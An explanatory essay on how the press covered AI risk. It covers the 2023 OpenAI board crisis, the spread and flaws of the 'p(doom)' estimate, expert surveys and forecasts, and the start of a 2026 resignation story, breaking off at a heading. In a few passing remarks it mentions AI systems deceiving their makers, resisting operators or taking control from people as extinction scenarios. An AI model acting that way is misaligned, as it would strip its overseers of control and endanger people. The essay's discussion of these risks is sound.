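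On Friday 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. Brockman resigned the same day. Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return, but on Sunday night the board made Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, interim chief executive. By Monday afternoon Microsoft, the largest investor, had offered Altman a job, and more than 95% of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him. Even Sutskever signed, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the affair. On Tuesday the company agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

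### Doomers, boomers and accelerationists

The accelerationist, who wants AI developed quickly, is a convenient opponent for the doomer. On the Saturday, Fortune (2023) reported that the exact cause of Altman's firing was still unclear, but that a "leading early theory" pointed to tension between OpenAI's nonprofit origins and its commercial power. It said this tension overlapped with a wider schism between "accelerationists" and "doomers". The same day, De Vynck, Tiku and Verma (2023) reported in the *Washington Post* article *Sam Altman’s ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* that some employees saw Altman's commercial push as a betrayal of the mission.

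Other headline writers were soon less cautious. *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023), an article in *The Economist*, had the subheading "Doomers and boomers are fighting for AI dominance", although its first paragraph said the board's reasons were unclear. Goudarzi (2023) put the division in the title, *A tale of two camps*. *The Nation* used religious language in *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith*. The Daily Beast went furthest with *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*, which stated Saturday's theory as fact.

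Altman was an odd fit for the role of accelerationist, since he had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction six months earlier. *The Economist* also noted that the camps had commercial interests, and described the doomers as early movers with deeper pockets and proprietary models. That description fits OpenAI under Altman, so by this measure he belonged to the same camp as the board that removed him.

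"Accelerationist" was used as loosely as "doomer". *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2023) divided the field into a school that feared an all-powerful AI, with Hinton as its example, and an opposing school led by LeCun, whose members were "often called 'accelerationists'". But someone can think the dangers are exaggerated, as LeCun does, without having a view on how fast companies should work.

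### What the sources could have known

The four directors said very little about why they had acted. The best evidence for the two-camp explanation came from Sutskever, who told a staff meeting that the removal was necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity". According to *OpenAI's alignment problem*, which Casey Newton wrote for Platformer the following Monday, some employees took this to mean that Altman had been moving too fast. They may have read too much into it, because Sutskever's words are almost exactly the company's mission statement, and a director could use them to justify removing a chief executive for almost any reason.

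Investors knew much less, since even Microsoft had learned of the decision only minutes before Altman did, but they talked anyway. Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023) reported that they were rallying to Altman in the "vacuum" the board had left, and quoted the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who called the removal a "Board coup". Reid Hoffman, an OpenAI investor, phoned around looking for embezzlement or sexual harassment and found neither. He was guessing when he told Microsoft's chief executive that effective altruism might be the cause. Chris Lehane has insisted that rogue effective altruists organised a coup, but he was advising Altman on publicity at the time.

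Two people closer to the events had already denied that safety was the reason for Altman's removal. On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with the company's safety practices and blamed a breakdown in communication. On Sunday Shear, whom the board had just appointed, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". Shear's wording did not rule out a more general disagreement, but any reporter who read Newton's article on Monday had access to both denials.

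The press kept describing two camps after the denials. Ten days later, CJR was still presenting the conflict between Toner, who wanted to go slowly, and Altman, who wanted to go fast, as representative of the whole field. Quillette's *To Accelerate or Decelerate AI* (2023), published in mid-December, set out to explain the "accel/decel" split "at the heart of the OpenAI power struggle", but acknowledged in its opening paragraph that the only insight into the affair came from "unattributed comments".

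### Why the explanation was so convenient

In a passage quoted by Reece (2025), the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey writes that the directors felt unable to reveal that Murati, the chief technology officer, had given them some of their most detailed evidence against Altman. Reporters could hardly have guessed that this was why the board stayed silent. The directors had counted on Murati, who was interim chief executive until Shear arrived, to calm the staff, but she led the revolt instead.

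Reporters therefore lacked an explanation, and some real facts seemed to provide one. Toner and McCauley had worked in the effective altruism movement, as Newton reported, and the movement's reputation had already suffered because one of its best-known followers, Sam Bankman-Fried, had defrauded customers of his cryptocurrency exchange. Toner had also co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, which had angered Altman. Their quarrel was much easier to personalise than a set of complaints about how Altman ran meetings.

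In their letter, OpenAI's staff said the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed would be "consistent with the mission". CJR explained that a ruined OpenAI could not build a dangerous AI, which makes the remark sound like a doomer's. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said the executives had warned that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that this would contradict its mission. He said Toner had replied, in effect, that a collapse would not contradict it, and that he had disagreed with her at the time. Her reply was a startling thing to tell people who were about to lose their jobs, but she gave it after the board had removed Altman, so it is poor evidence of why the board acted.

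### What the directors and executives said later

Toner gave her account in May 2024, on The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*. She said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and sometimes lied. According to her, two executives told the directors in October 2023 that they, too, couldn't trust him, used the phrase "psychological abuse", and sent screenshots. She said the press had "way overplayed" her paper and that its content didn't matter, but that after it was published Altman had lied to other directors to get her off the board.

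Hagey published an extract from her biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, in March 2025, and filled in much of the detail. The table sorts the main allegations. Hagey's come from summaries by Newton and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

| Stated reason | Who gave it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Altman said a safety board shared with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4, when it had approved one | Hagey | Honesty, about safety |
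| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without that board's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors | Hagey | Safety procedure and honesty |
| The directors learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter | Toner, Hagey | Honesty |
| Altman did not tell them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund | Toner, Hagey | Honesty |
| He told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, which McCauley had never said | Hagey | Honesty |
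| He promised two senior researchers that each could direct research | Hagey | Management |
| He told different executives opposite things | Murati | Management and honesty |
| OpenAI was developing AI too fast | Press reports in November 2023 | Safety dispute |

Some of these claims are weaker than they look. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* accepts that the board heard about ChatGPT on Twitter but points out that nobody has produced a rule requiring Altman to tell the board. The underlying model had been public since March 2022, and hardly anyone expected the chatbot to become so popular. Altman said he held the startup fund temporarily, for tax reasons.

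The allegations also have fewer independent witnesses than the table suggests. Sutskever had opened a 52-page memo to the three outside directors by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Under questioning in 2025, he agreed that most of the memo's screenshots, perhaps all, came from Murati. In one section he accused Altman of misreporting a company lawyer's view on whether a new model needed a safety review, but Sutskever had never asked the lawyer about it. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

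Murati has now testified herself, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Musk, a co-founder who now owns a competing AI company, accused Altman and others of betraying the nonprofit mission. Murati testified that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner told the court that no single act had led to the firing. She described a "pattern of behavior" involving "honesty and candor", according to Robertson and Lopatto's notes (2026). Altman answered that there had been misunderstandings. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

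Musk's lawyers wanted Altman to look dishonest, so they had a strong reason to emphasize this part of the story. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) noted that Musk had cast himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. That framing repeated the familiar story of safety against profit, with Musk as the new hero. Musk lost the case, but that doesn't settle whether Altman misled his directors in 2023.

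Sutskever is probably the most useful witness, because criticising Altman was against his financial interest. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion. He still testified that he had spent a year collecting evidence of Altman's dishonesty, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

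### The law firm's review

The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired in December 2023, carried out the fullest inquiry. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published the following March, they found that the old board had fired Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of worries about safety, security, the speed of development or the company's finances. They also found that the board's public statement had described its reasons accurately. They concluded that the board had been entitled to fire him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the board had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to reply.

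OpenAI had an interest in hearing that its products were not the problem, and it released only a summary of the inquiry (OODA Loop, 2024). *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* adds that no written report exists and that six people close to the inquiry alleged that its design limited transparency.

The finding about safety doesn't necessarily contradict Hagey, whose list includes two breaches of safety procedure. A director can object to being misled about a safety check without believing that the product is dangerous, just as a hospital's trustees might dismiss a manager who invented inspection results even if no patient was harmed.

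### What is left of the two camps

As far as anyone can now tell, a dispute over speed did not cause the firing. WilmerHale ruled it out, and Toner, who rejects much of OpenAI's version, also says the board fired Altman because it couldn't believe him. OpenAI has a motive to say this because it wants to look safe, and Toner has one because she doesn't want to look like a zealot. But their motives are different, and Murati's and Sutskever's testimony supports the same conclusion.

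The supposed doomers weren't a very cohesive group. The two directors with ties to effective altruism held two of the board's six votes. Sutskever, who cast a third vote to remove Altman, testified that he had thought Toner's paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and had at one point supported removing her from the board. D'Angelo, who cast the fourth, ran a technology company and stayed on the board after Altman returned. Murati is hard to assign to a side, because she provided the evidence against Altman and then signed the letter demanding his return.

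Still, fear of AI mattered in the crisis. Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI* portrays Sutskever as a man who took AGI seriously enough to talk of a bunker. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes her report that he told other directors he didn't think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI". Sutskever testified that on the weekend after the firing the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, and that he remembered Toner as the director most supportive of the idea. People who believe a company may build the most dangerous technology in history will hold its chief executive to a higher standard of honesty than they would other chief executives. It is impossible to know whether the board would have fired Altman without that belief, though Mowshowitz argues that lying to one director about another would justify dismissal anywhere.

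The second version of the story, safety against profit, has lasted better than the one about doomers against accelerationists. It explains fairly well why Altman came back. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the lead investor put the deal on hold when the board removed him. Toner acknowledges that some staff stood to make a lot of money, while others loved their team or feared for their jobs. Reporters who described a struggle between the nonprofit and the business had found a real conflict, but they wrongly assumed that it had also started the crisis.

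### The cost, and the corrections

Altman gained from the two-camp story because it turned a complaint about his honesty into a disagreement about technology, in which a reasonable person could side with him. The story hurt Toner most. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members*, reported her claim that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her during the crisis. Bilawal Sidhu, who interviewed her for The TED AI Show, admitted that the coverage had led him to expect a "techno pessimist who was standing in the way of progress", but he found that she thought plenty of AI needed no regulation.

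Safety staff suffered too, though it is harder to say how much the coverage contributed. Newton wrote on the Monday that AI safety people had been "made to look like laughingstocks". Six months later, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led the team working on how to control very advanced AI, left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team. Leike complained that management had given the team far too few resources, a real safety dispute that reporters could document. Sutskever said in his deposition that he left because he had a new idea that suited a new company.

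Some journalists corrected themselves quickly. The *Washington Post*, which had written of a "growing rift", later ran a headline, collected by Gwern, that sought the board's reasons in Altman's "polarizing past". *Fortune* was slower. In May 2024, its article *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) gave Toner's account at length and reported her denial that a technical advance had frightened the board, but still called her a "ringleader" and the directors "plotters".

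Newton made the clearest revision. In Platformer's *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI*, he called Hagey's account the best he had read and went through what the board could have told the public on the first day. He still thought the directors had failed as stewards of the company, as an extract in *Warum wurde Sam Altman 2024 gefeuert?* shows.

Even Hagey's extract opens with the old explanation, which is roughly the one in the Daily Beast's headline sixteen months earlier. At a dinner before the crisis, the investor Peter Thiel warns Altman that effective altruists have taken over OpenAI. In *OpenAI #12*, Mowshowitz, who shares many of the safety movement's fears and had sided with the board since 2023, complained that the rest of the article shows this to be false but that many readers wouldn't get that far.

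## The p(doom) question: how a forum shorthand became an interview habit

People in AI use "p(doom)" to mean a person's own estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Emmett Shear, for example, put his between 5% and 50% before he ran OpenAI for two days. Since 2023 reporters have asked for the figure so often that it now routinely follows the names of famous researchers in news stories.

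### From a sceptic's comment to a Senate forum

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" dates from May 2009, when the programmer Tim Tyler joined an argument about the end of the world on LessWrong, a web forum popular with the rationality movement. He wondered why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and suggested that some of them wanted attention. "Doom sells," he wrote, pointing to the notice the astronomer Martin Rees received for giving a probability of 0.5 near the start of his book *Our Final Century*.

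Tyler was writing about doom of every kind. In 2010 he applied the term to AI, advising readers not to get their p(doom) from Yudkowsky's institute because it wanted them to fund its efforts to save the world. Forum users who later searched for the term found no other use until late 2021, when the AI researcher Rohin Shah used it in a discussion that the institute published.

The term spread after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. That May the *Independent* ran the headline "ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'". The headline referred to Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI before it released ChatGPT. A week earlier he had published several estimates, including about 20% for an AI takeover and about 50% for humanity somehow ruining its future irreversibly within ten years of building powerful AI. The headline used the larger number. Alexander's list from the same spring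 gave Christiano's estimate as 10–20%.

By July *Fast Company* was offering to help readers calculate their score. The term reached its widest audience yet on 6 December, when Kevin Roose wrote about it in the *New York Times* under the headline "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric". He called it a "morbid new statistic". Shendruk (2026) quotes that phrase in *Stop trusting the extinction math* to dispute the word "statistic". Roose traced the term to Tyler, who told him he had used it without being too specific about the time scale or the meaning of "doom". This vagueness causes most of the problems with the number.

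The next day Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) said that a high number "means you're a doomer", someone who thinks AI is developing too fast and recklessly. But a person can think the risk is 20% and still work at an AI company, or think it is 1% and want the companies to slow down.

On the day of Roose's column, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a closed forum on AI risk by asking everyone there for a number. The Office of Senator Schumer's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* shows a mixed group that included Yoshua Bengio, the chief executive of Yudkowsky's institute and a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. According to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), the answers varied widely and some people declined to give one. A participant called it "kind of surreal". Schumer confirmed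 that the subject had come up but wouldn't give his own number. Senator Todd Young, another of the hosts, seemed wary of the exercise. He said in Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence* that it would be easy to sort the risk into "doomsday level" and "not doomsday level".

Podcasters took up the question too. One of them, Liron Shapira, made it a regular segment and the tagline of his show, *Doom Debates*. Others collected the answers into lists and had to turn whatever people had said into numbers. An online list of about forty names gives Holden Karnofsky's answer as 10–90%. But Karnofsky wrote in 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90% if somebody built very powerful AI soon. The same list dates an estimate by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, to May 2025, but it comes from a written interview of May 2011.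 Two of the entries belong to journalists, Roose (5–15%) and Casey Newton (5%).

Readers do consult these lists. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that he put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. The programmer Armin Ronacher then looked up "p(doom)" and found Dario Amodei's figure of 10–25%. In *P(doom)*, Ronacher (2026) took this to be the probability of "something bad happening", which is close to what Amodei says he means but very different from Hubinger's estimate of extinction.

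### What a reporter gets from asking

P(doom) suits the press well, even though Boykoff and Boykoff thought that speaking in probabilities put scientists at a disadvantage with the press. The number takes two seconds to say and fits in a headline, and a reporter who knows nothing about how AI works can ask for it and understand the reply.

The p(doom) question also lets reporters compare people who have never spoken to each other. A Windows Central headline set one researcher's 99.999999% chance that AI will end humanity against Elon Musk's 20%, and presented Musk's estimate as the conservative one. The comparison didn't require either man to respond to the other or explain his number. When someone changes their estimate, reporters have a new reason to cover an old topic. *Doom Debates* advertised one episode by saying that its guest, a live streamer, raised his p(doom) at the end.

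People who dislike the question still supply headlines. In September 2025 Jim VandeHei of Axios asked Amodei for his number on stage. "I really hate that term," Amodei said, and then gave a number, which Axios put in the headline of *Amodei on AI* (2025). In August 2026 Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, was cautious about giving an exact percentage for the chance that AI causes humanity's downfall. Fortune (2026) built its headline on the odds being "not zero". Readers learn very little from that, because almost nobody in the field would say the odds are zero.

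Geoffrey Hinton's answers show how repeated asking can lead an expert to give a number. In March 2023, before he left Google, a CBS interviewer asked him about the chances of AI wiping out humanity: "Can we put a number on that?" The interviewer had told him he could laugh the question off. Hinton said the chance was between "naught percent and 100 percent", laughed, and added that it was "not inconceivable". A forum post, *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*, records the exchange because many articles had quoted only those last two words. By 2025 he was giving interviewers 10–20%, usually with a warning that it was a guess. Headlines seldom include that warning, and his first answer was arguably more honest.

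### Five people in one list

On 9 September 2026, while Hubinger's estimate was still spreading, Axios published *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026). Scribner wrote that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and that "doom" means extinction to some people and social collapse or loss of control to others. He then listed five well-known people's answers. The table pairs each answer with what the person seems to have meant by it, in the Axios article or elsewhere.

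| Person | Answer in the list | Outcome | Deadline | Where the answer came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | The end of humanity | None in the list; 100 years elsewhere | A YouTube video |
| Yann LeCun | No number: "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Undefined | None | His own post on X |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | AI "will end humanity" in one talk, "something terrible" in another | None | An Axios column of June 2025, which repeated earlier remarks |
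| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | A "catastrophic outcome" in the list; things going "really, really badly" in his own words | None | The same Axios column |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI taking control from people, in a 2025 interview | None in the list; 20 years in another talk | A CNN interview of August 2026 |

Scribner reported no conditions for any of them, such as that somebody builds superhuman AI or that governments do nothing to stop it.

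Hinton's number has changed meaning most often. TechSpot reported that in his 2025 CBS interview he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI eventually taking control. This matches his words in Fortune about systems that get much smarter than people and "just take over". On the day of Scribner's list, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gave the same range as his estimate of human extinction. Machines that took control might kill everyone or might keep people around, so someone could consistently put loss of control at 20 percent and extinction at 2 percent.

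Much the same happened to Amodei. On stage he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Those figures leave no room for a mixed outcome, so he was probably speaking loosely. Things could also go really badly without human extinction, for instance if a dictator used AI to hold power permanently. But three months earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had put Amodei's range beside Musk's, concluded that the makers of AI see a chance of perhaps one in five that it "wipes away our species", and asked readers whether they would board a plane at those odds.

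Yampolskiy's number is the most precise and probably the least informative. A 99.99% chance of doom leaves humanity one chance in 10,000 of surviving, and the 99.999999% in the Windows Central headline leaves one in 100 million, but both figures express the same opinion, that there is practically no hope.

The five estimates also aren't independent, although listing them together makes them look that way, so a reader who averages them will count some opinions twice. Musk's number is partly Hinton's. At the Cannes Lions advertising festival in 2024, Musk said that he generally agreed with Hinton, who thought there was a "10, 20 percent probability of something terrible happening". Hinton said the same year that his own independent impression was above 50%, and that he came down to 10–20% after considering everything, including what others think.

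### What the question leaves open

*Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists several questions that people answer when asked for their p(doom). One is whether AI will kill us within five to ten years, and another is whether it will do so within 80 to 200 years. People may also assume that AGI or superintelligence already exists and estimate whether we would die shortly afterwards. In a footnote, King adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently meant the chance that AI ever kills us.

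People who agree about the risk can give very different figures just because they have different time periods in mind. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% in every decade. The chance of surviving a century is then 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%, so the chance of extinction within the century is about 65%. One researcher could say 10%, meaning the next decade, and another could say 65%, meaning the next century. They would hold the same view, but a headline would present them as disagreeing.

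The conditions attached to an estimate can also change the number. In July 2023 Bengio told Australia's ABC that he had arrived at about 20%, based partly on a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level ability within a decade. If all the danger came from cases where it did, his estimate conditional on that happening would be about 40%, and he could honestly have given either number.

People also mean different things by "doom". *Disambiguating Doom*, a forum post, distinguishes between the death of billions, human extinction, and the loss of much of the value the future might have had. Some people who expect AI to kill nearly everybody still give a p(doom) close to zero, because they think it would keep a few thousand humans alive to study. Scott Aaronson, at 2% in Alexander's 2023 list, gave a range of 5–50% in the autumn of 2026, and explained that its width depended on the definition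 of doom.

### Three headlines from one survey

Respondents to a survey all answer the same question, which removes some of these problems. In 2023 AI Impacts, Katja Grace's group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. In one version of the question, researchers estimated how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within the next 100 years. The median and mean in the table come from that version, but the share covers several wordings of the question.

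| Statistic | Result | A headline it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Median, the answer in the middle | 5% | AI researchers put extinction risk at 1 in 20 |
| Mean, the ordinary average | 14.4% | AI researchers see a 1-in-7 chance of extinction |
| Share giving at least 10% | 38% to 51%, depending on the wording | As many as half of AI researchers see at least a 1-in-10 chance of extinction |

To see how all three can be true, suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 56%. The median is 5%. The mean is 14.4%, because the 56% answer pulls it up. Two of the five, or 40%, gave at least 10%. An editor who wanted to reassure readers could restate the median as half of AI researchers putting the risk at 5% or lower.

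These headlines report the numbers correctly, but they all shorten the outcome to extinction and so overstate what the researchers said. The *New Yorker*'s sentence about Grace's survey gave a share of this kind without the threshold, so readers couldn't tell whether the researchers had a 10% chance in mind or a 60% one. The median is the best single number for a typical researcher's view, but the share better shows how many researchers are seriously worried.

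In the 2024 survey that Alexander cited, over half of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median was at least 10%. The apparent doubling since 2023 may come from the wording of the question, because 51% of respondents had already given at least 10% when asked with one of the 2023 wordings, so that median was also at least 10%.

A more recent survey of 272 experts, by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, asked about the years 2025 to 2030. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities, 21% from cyberattacks and weapons, and 12.8% from false information. These numbers are much higher, despite the much shorter period, because catastrophic harm is a broader category than extinction. Scribner's article charts the results under the headline "Here's how AI could kill us all", so some readers will have taken 21.5% for the chance of extinction.

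### Objections to the number

Hinton himself made the simplest objection to these estimates in the CNN interview from which Scribner took the 10–20% figure. He said that anybody who gives one is "really just making a wild guess" and reporting a gut feeling. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he had said the same at a public session where he gave 20% within 20 years. LeCun, who disagrees with him about nearly everything else in this area, also calls any such estimate a wild guess.

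Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that such guesses are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from well-tested physics. There are no past cases of extinction by AI and no tested theory of it, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. In a passage Shendruk quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor write that forecasters have no "special knowledge, evidence, or models" that make their hunches better than anyone else's.

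That last step may go slightly too far. Someone who trains AI models can judge better than most people whether a company could detect a deceptive one. But a p(doom) also depends on how governments react, how companies compete and what goals a future AI would have, and no one is an expert in all of that. Even the report on the AI Impacts survey acknowledged signs that its respondents were not accurate forecasters.

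Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and points out that when a famous expert gives a number, only the expert's reputation supports it. This explains why the question works so well with the sources reporters already prefer. An unknown researcher can persuade readers who follow a careful argument, but the researcher's p(doom) is useless to a newspaper.

Readers may also misunderstand what kind of number p(doom) is. Axios observed in September 2026 that people inside a lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while outsiders hear it as they would a 10% risk from a plane or a drug. It compared this to a Boeing safety chief announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison is fair as a question about how much danger people should accept, but it misleads about how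 well the risk is known, because estimates of aviation risk come from a century of flights and crashes.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complains that p(doom) has no defined parts. Risk analysts often multiply a hazard by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. For a flood, these would be the chance of high water, the houses in its path and how badly water damages them. An engineer who knows these parts can raise the houses or build a wall, but a single percentage doesn't show what to fix. In talk of AI extinction the hazard is just "AI", which Benthall finds far too imprecise, and he asks what outcome could be as bad as extinction.

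Some of the firmest opponents of p(doom) think the danger is great. Yudkowsky regularly appears on the lists, usually at more than 95%, and people often assume that he invented the term. According to *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he has asked people to stop using it. He said he had spent two decades telling people not to go to parties and trade made-up dates for the arrival of powerful AI, only for them to invent p(doom) and trade that instead. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. A reporter who asked that would learn something about the person's beliefs and could check whether anyone has proposed such a policy.

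Other critics on LessWrong say that the number doesn't show what people expect humanity to do. A researcher may give a low p(doom) because she is sure that governments will see the danger and stop in time. She may want a ban as much as Yudkowsky does, but she will appear among the unworried in a list of estimates. Pichai made a similar point on Fridman's podcast in 2025. He said he was optimistic about p(doom) although he thought the underlying risk was "actually pretty high", because people would be more likely to rally against the risk as it grew. Fridman gave his own estimate as 10%, which is easier to quote than Pichai's answer but less informative.

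The economist and columnist Tim Harford notes in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) that people make predictions for many reasons besides wanting to know the future. Some predictions are small talk. Others attract attention or build a reputation, as with Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose methods worked poorly but who heavily advertised his successes. A chief executive's p(doom) may be sincere and still serve one of these purposes. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* is therefore better than most lists, because it marks the people who build or fund AI systems, groups estimates by the reasoning behind them, and advises care in comparing the numbers directly.

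Harford also doubts that an accurate number would help much. He retells a story about planners at a large mainframe maker who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't ask what form that power would take. The market was moving to laptops and games consoles. Even if their forecast was right, the planners couldn't have worked out from it what to build.

### Why people go on giving one

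Anyone who has to act under uncertainty makes some estimate, even if they never state it. A government that spends nothing on preventing an AI catastrophe is behaving as if the chance were negligible or nothing could be done. Stating the estimate as a number at least lets other people criticise it.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of an institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He later wrote in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. The arithmetic is right for a world of more than eight billion people, although the 0.1% is only a supposition. The calculation requires an estimate of how much an action would lower the risk, but not a p(doom),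 because the result is the same whether the risk starts at 5% or 50%. Interviewers hardly ever ask how much an action would lower the risk.

Defenders of p(doom) also say that words are less precise than numbers. According to *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer for newcomers to AI safety, "I'm optimistic" may mean a p(doom) below 1% to one person and below 20% to another. Someone who says 20% is describing a degree of confidence, like a fan who would accept four-to-one odds on a team that had never played its opponent. The comparison is limited because a fan who keeps losing bets learns to make better ones, but a bet on human extinction could never be paid out.

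Forum users have a more practical version of the argument. Many AI safety researchers are cheerful in person and don't volunteer how bad they think things are. If asked how high the risk is, they say "high", as a climate scientist might about warming. Asking for a number gets a more specific answer, even from people who first complain about the question.

Shapira, the *Doom Debates* host, defends the question by pointing to his own guests' answers. He concedes that if everyone answered between 10% and 90%, arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests fall outside that range or object to giving a probability at all. When Max Tegmark debated the policy writer Dean Ball on the show, Tegmark answered above 90% and Ball below 0.1%, and Shapira thought this gap explained most of their disagreement about policy. That is a good reason to ask the question at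 the start of a two-hour debate. But a news story usually has room only for the number, so the reader learns roughly as much as they would from the word "doomer".

### Forecasts with a deadline

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute made the most thorough attempt to ask the question precisely. It surveyed 169 people about threats to humanity, with defined outcomes and dates. Some were specialists in AI or other dangers, and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert at 3%. The median was highest among specialists in existential risk as a whole, at 4.75%, according to Shendruk, who adds that answers in nearly every group ranged from 0% to about 75%.

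The participants had months to persuade one another, but the superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates still differed by about a factor of eight. Shendruk concludes that combining baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. But one participant, who found it frustrating to argue about even a well-defined p(doom), said the exercise had shown him that people disagreed mainly about whether AI would transform the world this century at all. AI has since improved faster than either group expected, which is a reason to distrust the lowest estimates.

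The AI experts' 3% and the 5% median from the 2023 survey are well below the figures Hinton, Musk and Amodei give. These estimates cover different outcomes and dates, so the gap is hard to measure. Still, a reader who knew only the famous numbers would probably have overestimated how worried a typical expert was in those years.

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters well known, is now part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a project whose forecasters are AI systems. Harford explains that they estimate the chances of AI causing disasters of several sizes. The smallest would kill a thousand people or cost a billion pounds, and the largest would kill a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Their estimate for a catastrophe from any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics,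 is 8.5% by 2050.

Because these forecasts have definitions and dates, a reader can compare them with other claims. If AI killed everyone within ten years, it would also have killed a billion people by 2050. So anyone who puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% must disagree with the AIRO forecasters, however either side defines doom. It is almost impossible to find such a definite disagreement in the Axios list.

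The smaller disasters matter most for testing forecasters, because people will find out within a few years whether AI has caused a billion-pound loss or a thousand deaths. Forecasters who were badly wrong about those will deserve less trust about the rest. Being right would prove less, because someone could judge the smaller dangers well and extinction badly. A thousand people might die because a hospital relied on faulty software, while the extinction scenarios mostly involve a system that resists its operators. It is also odd to ask AI systems how dangerous AI is, since they learned much of what they know from human writing, including the estimates in the lists, and the companies that build such systems have an interest in the answer.

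## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the 10% figure, September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. That estimate, his p(doom), reached the American evening news that month. The insider who quits was already a familiar character to reporters, but no earlier resignation had drawn nearly as large an audience.

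### From an exclusive to the evening news

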